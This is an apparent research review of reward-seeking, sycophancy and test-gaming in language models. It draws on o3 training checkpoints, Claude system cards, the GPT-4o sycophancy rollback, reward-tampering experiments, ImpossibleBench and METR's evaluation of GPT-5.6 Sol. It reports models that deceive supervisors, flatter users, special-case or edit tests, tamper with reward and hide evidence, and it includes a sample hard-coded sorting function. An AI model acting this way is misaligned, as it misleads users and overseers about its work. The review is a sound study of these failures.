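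In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model explicitly chose the grader over the leadership. It noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, but concluded that the grader would reject that answer because the tests would fail. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and went ahead. In another transcript, the same checkpoint mentioned the grader's preference for single quotes but not the leadership's preference for double quotes. Some of the grader gap may therefore come from which preference the model considers, rather than which one it chooses when it considers both. The researchers picked both transcripts by hand, so the examples don't show how common each kind of reasoning is.

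The pattern also appeared on a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. The early checkpoint's behavior depended only a little on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily.

### After training that rewarded cheating

If reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, training that openly rewards cheating might increase it further. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on coding tasks that rewarded only passing the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in these two models and in the originals.

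On list comprehensions in the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's independent observation that its gpt-oss model learned to pursue reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The comparison is slightly biased against Kimi K2.5, since the documents were all about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

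The documents never mentioned test files or any other way to cheat. A habit of editing tests would not explain why the model also changed its quotation marks, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader tendency to do what graders like. But this conclusion assumes that the grader gap is a valid measure, and the researchers also use the same result as evidence that it is, so the experiment supports the two claims together better than either one alone.

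The test also covered the unmodified models, which anyone can download and use. The original gpt-oss-120b followed the grader by an average of 33 points without anyone training it to cheat, while the original Kimi K2.5 barely followed it at all.

### Limits of the grader gap

The o3 results, by contrast, describe checkpoints that OpenAI never released. The public o3 went through safety training afterwards, and in the toy environment it followed the reward hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training may have removed some of the reward-seeking, or it may have taught the model to recognize such tests. The results also come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but much weaker evidence of how much the models people use do it.

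Finetuning may also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues did not compare their finetuned models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they can't rule out side effects. For example, some of the same researchers once used documents to try to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn things if it scored too well on a benchmark. The finetuned model sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer smart enough to do well, so it did badly on purpose.

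A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. If a new model shows no gap, it may not be seeking reward, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task. In early trials, a model often answered direct questions about the grader correctly but did not use the information when writing code. The team had to adjust its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and even the final recipe left recall low on some sets of tasks. Future models could also become good enough at spotting implanted beliefs to ignore them.

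The gap is measured only between the parties the researchers thought to include. A model might care less about its grader than about something they left out, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. People have disagreed about whether results from the toy environment could settle this. One view is that only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would go after such obvious bait, since a schemer would see that it was giving itself away. The reply is that a schemer might expect to get away with it, because it could work out that developers are unlikely to do expensive retraining over a hint it chased in a toy problem. The late checkpoint's reasoning was also so convoluted that almost any motive could be read into it.

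Researchers might eventually help settle the question by using synthetic documents to change what a model believes its scores lead to, rather than what it believes the grader likes.

### Signs of graders inside Claude

The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models also report on grader awareness, which is any sign that a model is thinking about how somebody will score its work. This is a weaker finding than reward-seeking, because the model may not act on those thoughts.

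Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes cases from early in training where the model speculated about graders that nobody had mentioned. Most involved operating ordinary software on a bare test machine. While adding a post to a shop's social media scheduler, for example, the model considered what "the grader" would check, listed the likely checks and ticked them off. In another case, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, rather than asking the user about it.

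Anthropic found this concerning because it implied that the model at that stage prioritized appearing successful over actually succeeding. The company saw no clear cases in the finished model, whose behavior had also improved. When researchers asked Opus 4.8 to summarize coding work that had partly failed, it left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

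The company also looked for grader awareness that the model didn't express in its output. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short English descriptions. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, applied the tool at 50 random points in each, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions were about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they found unexpressed grader awareness that the prompt hadn't suggested. In 0.5%, the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader, although some of those prompts had mentioned grading.

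These figures are rough because the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic doesn't trust it to give precise rates. The true rate could be higher, since 50 points are a small part of a long episode. The figures are also averages over training, so they may not apply to the finished model.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic focused its search for reward-seeking on coding. It grouped the training environments by how easily a model could exploit an AI grader. Signs of grader awareness were much more common in the easily exploited environments, and signs of gaming appeared almost nowhere else. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency blog that summarized the card, about 24% of episodes in those environments showed hidden awareness and 6% showed gaming. A separate method, which compared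 the network's activity with its activity on sentences about being graded, flagged the same episodes.

In one example of this hidden reasoning, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's saved history, which nothing in the task told it not to use. It matched its work to that solution and described its choice as sensible engineering. The autoencoder's description of the network's activity at that point was about making the choice look like good practice and not just "matching the grader". The agent's final report didn't mention the solution it had found.

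Grader awareness in the easily exploited environments also increased during training on all three of Anthropic's measures. The increase was larger for simple awareness than for gaming. This fits the rise that Højmark and colleagues found in o3, another company's model, using a very different method.

To find out whether the model's awareness of being graded affected its behavior, the researchers identified the pattern of activity that goes with being graded and subtracted it from the network while the model worked. The model then flagged minor decisions as judgment calls less often, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and announced less often that it had followed the user's instructions. Anthropic believes its graders encourage all three behaviors. The model's reward also fell. The substance of its code stayed largely the same, and the researchers saw no dramatic increase in bad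 behavior.

This is the closest the card comes to measuring reward-seeking, because it shows that thinking about a grader affected what the model did. The effect was mostly on habits of presentation, though. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, those habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must have mattered too. Anthropic ran these experiments on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released, and did not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment.

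By September 2026, the company's review of training data for the next models in the series, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covered verbalized grader awareness. The company also found that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task. This helps users, but a reward-seeking model that expected someone to check its work would also make fewer false claims.

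## Is sycophancy a form of approval-seeking?

Most experiments on reward-seeking use coding tasks, where the grader is usually a program. When the judge is a person, sycophancy is the behavior that looks most like approval-seeking. It means telling people what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. A model that wanted approval would often flatter people, but a model could also flatter out of habit, and few studies of sycophancy can show which is the cause.

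"Sycophancy" can mean flattery or the motive of seeking approval. Cotra defined her sycophant, one of the three kinds of job applicant in her analogy, by that motive, and a system that has it need not flatter anyone. In one of her examples, a biotechnology model earns approval by developing vaccines quickly, so it secretly releases pathogens that it can then cure.

Researchers who test chatbots define sycophancy by the model's behavior. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the model shifts toward it, and this makes the answer less accurate, weakens its independent reasoning or leaves out a needed correction. Comforting someone who is upset can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. None of the conditions depends on what the model wants. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*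 (2025), a review of such tests, warns that automated tests may be unable to identify which factors shape the behavior.

Suppose the manager from the earlier example writes a memo arguing that her plant is safe and asks her AI agent what it thinks. The memo doesn't mention the failed valves. If the agent knows about them and praises the memo anyway, it is being sycophantic. It might want her approval or a high mark from some other grader, or it might simply praise whatever people show it.

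### How ratings can teach flattery

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the people who rate a model's answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested. The assistants wrongly admitted to mistakes, repeated users' errors and gave biased feedback.

The researchers then looked at which answers people had preferred in Anthropic's training data. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, although they also tended to favor truthful answers. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A reward model trained on such choices partly rewards agreement, and reinforcement learning then makes agreement more common.

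A model can learn sycophancy even if its raters have good judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters often reward agreement because the user is right. The model may still learn that agreeing earns reward whether or not the user is right.

Their own measurements, made at Meta, suggest that raters' preference for agreeable answers is fairly weak. In one Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries.

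But the averages hide a large difference between the datasets. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. People may be worse judges when the mistaken claim is their own, although the two datasets differ in other ways too.

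### The GPT-4o update

A weak preference can have large effects if developers train on it heavily. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

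OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the feedback signal may not have been the only cause.

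Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those the company used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on whether people liked the answers. If training on users' approval rewards flattery, a flattering model will also do well in a trial that measures their approval. The testers who had doubts judged the model by a different standard.

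### Flattery before any ratings

Ratings may not cause most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when challenged, sided with a user's stated opinion, and flattered users who described personal situations. The table averages their results across the three models.

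| Stage of training | Abandons a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Flatters in personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text only | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After imitating sample answers | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After training on preferences | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Finished model | 52% | 93% | 78% |

Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest increase came earlier, when the models learned to imitate sample answers and became much more flattering about personal matters. Late in training, the models also sided more with users' opinions. That rise came mostly from OLMo 3, after a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

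The copies in the first row had only learned to predict text, so they couldn't have learned to want reward by receiving it. They still sided with the user's opinion 72% of the time, probably because text that follows a person's description of her views tends to fit those views. Sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a model seeks approval.

The study doesn't rule out that ratings contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI says its sample answers come from people or from existing models. If an existing model learned to flatter from ratings, a new model could learn it by imitating that model's answers. The three models in the study are also much smaller than the one behind ChatGPT, and their results don't show what happens when a company trains on clicks from its own users. The GPT-4o update suggests that such training can make sycophancy much worse, wherever it first came from.

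### Flattery in full view

Sycophancy can happen when a grader is present but mistaken. The grader reads the whole answer and still gives it a high mark, so the model doesn't need to hide anything.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from several companies. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, on average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault. Across all the types of question in the study, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

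In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. If a company had used those ratings as a reward, it would have trained its model to give worse advice.

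A newer model shows a similar conflict between accuracy and approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They gave one version standing instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another standing instructions to agree and validate, and the third no special instructions. They repeatedly challenged each version on factual questions and measured how often it sided with users' opinions.

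| Instructions | Sides with the user's opinion | Accuracy when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss public policy or get feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. They may have been reacting partly to its tone, since the instructions that made it more accurate also included pointing out flaws. The most flattering version was rated no better than the one with no special instructions, so a model seeking high ratings from these users would have gained little by flattering them more than it already did.

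We can't tell from these studies whether models have become less sycophantic over time, because the studies use different tests on different models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did compare 14 models on the same 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 points. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore be more sycophantic than the same model in a test without that information.

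### Pleasing the user and pleasing the grader

A user who clicks thumbs-up is also the grader, so an answer that pleases the user also pleases the grader. In much of training, the user and the grader are separate. The raters for Anthropic's dataset were paid workers who chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Often the grader is another language model, and the user exists only as text in a prompt.

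A grader of that kind can reward flattery that pleases no actual user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalog of several thousand values for ones that sound admirable but might lead an automated judge to favor sycophantic answers. They chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasized one of these values, and compared it with models whose judges played the same value down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the value had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. Emphasizing values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

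The grader and the user can also want opposite things. The manager may hope to hear that her memo is excellent, while a strict examiner will later mark the agent's feedback for accuracy. An agent that seeks the examiner's approval will then tell her about the valves. She may be annoyed, but she gets better advice than she would from an agent that seeks her approval. If the examiner instead rewards encouragement, an agent that seeks the examiner's approval will praise the memo even when the manager has asked for blunt criticism.

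### Would the flattery stop if it stopped paying?

A model that flatters in order to win approval should stop when flattery no longer wins any. One way to test this is to tell the model that flattery is unwelcome. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first is similar, and it reduced agreement with users' opinions by 17 points, to 54.8%. That is close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored users' opinions, if users were evenly split between the two possible answers.

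So the behavior isn't a fixed reflex, but that doesn't make it approval-seeking. A well-meaning model would also follow an instruction to be accurate. The researchers gave this instruction where a developer normally sets a model's role, not as a user asking for fewer compliments. An instruction to flatter changed the model's behavior about as much in the other direction, and ordinary obedience would explain both results.

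Some informal evidence also suggests that flattery-like behavior can continue when the user objects. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* attributes one example, Claude Opus's displays of success, to "an overpowering urge".

Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers to an average of 46% of classification questions. It also cites a finding that sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim. Both results could come from habits triggered by particular phrases, but an approval-seeker would respond to the same phrases, because a claim reveals what the user would like to hear and an expression of doubt suggests that she wants a different answer.

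The effect of personal information is just as hard to interpret. An approval-seeker would use a profile to work out what a particular person wants to hear, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a past conversation raised inappropriate agreement even when it came from a different person. Working out the current user's wishes therefore can't be the whole explanation. The personal tone of the conversation may be enough to make a model more agreeable.

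A better test would make the model believe that its grader and its users want different things. One copy of the model would learn that graders value candor while users want praise, and a second copy would learn the reverse. Both would then give feedback on a flawed memo. The table shows the expected feedback from four kinds of model.

| Model | Graders prize candor, users want praise | Graders prize praise, users want candor |
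|---|---|---|
| Seeks the grader's approval | Candid | Flattering |
| Seeks the user's approval | Flattering | Candid |
| Flatters by habit | Flattering | Flattering |
| Cares about the user's interests | Candid | Candid |

Højmark and colleagues developed the method this test would need, and on short coding tasks it correctly identified models they had trained to please either graders or users. One of the researchers told a reader that the method could measure sycophancy, but that the team had done little to explore its other uses. Their closest result is that a late version of o3 kept or broke a promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. If the same model's feedback on a memo also depended on the grader, its flattery would be reward-seeking. But keeping a promise is a different kind of honesty from telling someone that her work is bad, and a model might treat them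 differently.

### From flattery to tampering

Even if sycophancy begins as a habit, rewarding it might teach a model something more general. Denison and colleagues tested this in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, starting with easy ones. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, they gave the model a task they never trained it on, in which it had access to a copy of its own training code and could raise its reward by editing the program that calculated it.

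The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials.

A habit of repeating people's politics wouldn't by itself lead a model to rewrite a reward program. The training seems to have occasionally taught the model something broader, such as to look for whatever raises the score. When the researchers trained the sycophancy away, tampering fell substantially, so the two behaviors probably shared a cause. But tampering didn't stop completely, and training the model to be harmless had no significant effect on it.

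The experiment showed only that this can happen. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private place to plan. Sycophancy was one of several exploits in the series, so the result also doesn't show that flattery alone would have led to tampering.

Later work used more realistic training. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, took a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus and trained it on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew to be exploitable. The resulting model was also willing to tamper with its reward. Its written reasoning often expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, which is more direct evidence of a motive than Denison and colleagues' counts of tampering. The researchers labeled one pattern in this reasoning "grader sycophancy" and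 flagged it in 27% of episodes, as Naboulsi (2026) notes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

This model was sycophantic toward the grader, which could make it dangerous to everyone else. In one test, it gave advice on building biological weapons because it thought the grader wanted it to. When a test had no clear grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. It had learned this behavior in environments that rewarded cheating, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that learned only to flatter its users would act as dangerously.

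## Is writing code only to pass the tests a form of reward-seeking?

When the grader is a set of tests, a model can't win it over with praise. The nearest equivalent is code that passes the tests without solving the general problem, which programmers call special-casing. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and her tests try it on three lists. A model could write this in Python:

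```python
def sort_list(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if items == [9, 7]:
        return [7, 9]
    if items == [5, 5, 4]:
        return [4, 5, 5]
    return items
```

The function passes all three tests, so it earns the same full reward as a real sorting function, and training reinforces it just as strongly. But it returns any other list unchanged, without an error message. The developer sees that the tests passed and assumes the function works. She may find out otherwise only when another part of her program that relies on sorted lists produces wrong results.

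A model doesn't need to cheat on a sorting task, because Python has a built-in function for sorting. The incentive to special-case the tests arises mostly when an honest solution is difficult or the tests are wrong.

### An early account

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model usually started by trying several general solutions, running the tests and debugging. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote the expected answer for a failing test directly into the code, or changed the test to match what its code produced. It often labeled the special case in a comment.

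Anthropic said its model wrote code only to pass the tests because of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The problem was rare in normal use, and people who tried the model before its release didn't notice it, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic changed its training, which made the behavior less common. It also suggested that developers ask for general solutions in the model's standing instructions and watch for unexpected edits to test files.

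In a chat for users of the Lean proof checker, Taucher (2025) quoted Anthropic's May 2025 system card, which distinguishes hard-coding, where a program outputs the expected values directly, from special-casing, where the solution isn't general enough. The sorting function is an example of both.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to count how often models cheat, because a bad program may just be a mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software from two existing benchmarks, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written tasks.

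Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single altered test expects a wrong answer. For example, one puzzle asks how many numbers in a given range meet certain conditions. The right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a contradictory copy is added, so a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions tell models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they find a wrong one, so a model that passes has broken its instructions.

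GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more on the repairs, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for them, changed when two values count as equal, or had the program track earlier calls so it could give a different answer the next time.

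A pass shows that a model disobeyed, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a test that wrongly expected two copies of something to be different. It changed the test to expect them to match and added a comment explaining why the original couldn't be right. This counted as cheating because the model had been told not to change the tests, but the correction was sound and the model made it openly.

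On tasks that can be done honestly, cheating is harder to separate from poor work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but agents using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Across all the agents, the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler", which should translate any code into a form that a computer can run. The program worked by looking up memorized test inputs.

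Zhao and colleagues probably go too far in treating the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show it. An agent may honestly build every part of a database and still fail to make the parts work together. Lack of skill widens the gap but doesn't help a model pass an impossible test, which could explain why weaker models had larger gaps on these projects even though stronger models generally cheated more on the impossible repairs.

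### Rates in 2026

Models released in 2026 still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from the company's own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, and on 37.5% when discouraged, so the discouragement reduced its cheating much less.

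Cheating that earns reward in training is far rarer. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic searched coding episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Such attempts succeeded and earned reward in about 0.06% of episodes for Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But on a set of environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the search flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends on context.

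The same card helps explain why developers keep rewarding behavior they don't want. Anthropic found that about half of its environments for training models to operate a computer either rewarded hacking or made it possible. The company had checked new environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks, and it hadn't retested older environments after improving its checks. It temporarily removed the faulty environments from future training.

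Benchmark scores can also include answers that a model looked up. In 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a popular coding benchmark under stricter conditions that limited access to known fixes, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study on another benchmark, and the company stopped treating that model's standard score there as reliable. Looking up a known fix is different from special-casing, but both make the score overstate how well the model can solve the problem itself.

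### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing measurement

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not measure its abilities because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating.

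| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could underestimate it. Counting the run as a success credits the model with skill it may not have. Leaving out the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours was well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

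METR noted that the wording of its prompts and tasks could also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to hide misconduct. If a future model showed much less of this behavior, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

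### A learned habit

The simplest explanation for special-casing is that it worked in training and became a habit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior fits this well. The model special-cased mainly after repeated failures, in a particular kind of coding environment, and often labeled the special cases. A system trying to impress a grader that might read the code would have left out the labels.

Models also differ in how they cheat. In a sample of transcripts from the conflicting repairs that Zhong and colleagues studied, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. A strong preference for one method looks like a habit, while using several suggests that a model is looking for whatever will work. But a reward-seeker would also have no reason to try other methods if editing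 the tests always worked.

Blocking a model's usual way of cheating gives a better indication of whether it is determined to pass. When the researchers stopped edits to the tests from counting, cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 fell sharply. A model determined to pass would have had a reason to switch methods once it saw that its edits had failed, though it might not have thought of another method or been able to make one work.

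Models can also pick up this tendency without being rewarded for it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. Depending on the documents, this training increased or decreased the models' reward hacking. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model may write code only to pass the tests partly because it has read that models like it do so.

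Mallen of Redwood Research doesn't count rote hard-coding as fitness-seeking, because a model can do it without caring about the consequences of passing the tests. He suspects that such models are less dangerous than fitness-seekers, partly because they are less ambitious.

Habit probably best explains Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior. It fits GPT-5 less well, because a small change in instructions nearly eliminated that model's cheating on the puzzles.

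### A misreading of the user

A model might special-case the tests because it thinks the user wants them to pass above all else. Programmers often treat tests as the most precise statement of what a program should do. If the written description and the tests conflict, following the tests can be reasonable.

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles, all of which prohibited changing the tests. In the loosest, they asked the model to follow the written task and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code around the tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. The strictest prompt hardly changed its results on ordinary puzzles.

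Letting models end the task by asking for human help also reduced cheating. In the main experiment, a model that failed the tests got feedback and had to keep going. When models could ask for help instead, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Some of the cheating may therefore have happened because models had no accepted way to report that a task was impossible. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

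Even instructions that seem clear can leave room for interpretation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies ways of cheating on coding tasks, describes an agent that was told not to modify the tests. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then added a separate test file to the project's tests. The paper labels this tampering. But programmers often write an extra test to reproduce a bug, and an agent could sincerely believe that adding a test was different from modifying one.

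OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior, blaming "overeagerness to complete the task" and "interpreting user instructions too permissively", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI had tried the model on real coding tasks from its employees, and in about 1 task in 400 the model did something a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. Reading instructions too loosely might explain the uploads, but it is hard to see which instruction a model could have misread as permission to invent results.

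Misunderstanding also can't explain much of the cheating that continues under strict instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the prompt that told it to stop. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting repairs under strict instructions, and a looser prompt raised that only to 66%. In some of these cases, the code gave different answers to the same question, which no user is likely to want. The model may have lost track of the instruction during a long task, but it wasn't following any sensible reading of the request.

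So misreading is a good explanation for some cheating under vague instructions, but not for cheating that directly violates clear ones. When misreading is the cause, the system is well-meaning and needs better instructions.

### Pursuit of the score

A reward-seeker would special-case the tests whenever it expected this to score better than an honest attempt. Special-casing the tests for a sorting function is therefore a poor example of reward-seeking, because a real sorting function would score just as well. Conflicting tests are more revealing because an honest solution can't pass them.

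GPT-5's near-perfect obedience to the strictest prompt doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because an instruction not to satisfy faulty tests also suggests that the grader will penalize doing so. The option to ask for human help is just as ambiguous, since a model might take it for the answer the researchers wanted.

Reasoning about the grader is more direct evidence of reward-seeking. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes fitting code to the visible tests from "evaluator-aware patching", where an agent thinks about hidden tests or how the benchmark works when deciding on its final code. An agent needs only the three lists to write the sorting function, but an evaluator-aware agent also has some idea of who or what will judge its work, which is part of what it means to be a reward-seeker.

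Training can produce something like score-seeking. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments where cheating was possible. Both models kept cheating in new environments with a different structure, and the trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. These results, and the larger grader gaps that Højmark and colleagues measured after similar training, make score-seeking a better explanation for these models than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

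Hiding the shortcut is also evidence that the model didn't simply misread what the user wanted, because a model that thinks the user has allowed something has no obvious reason to conceal it. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior, and that OpenAI's own incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Not all of these incidents involved tests, and a schemer or a model imitating a guilty person might also hide what it did.

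A plausible excuse is harder to interpret. In one of the impossible repairs, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and said this preserved "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Another Claude model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the repairs.

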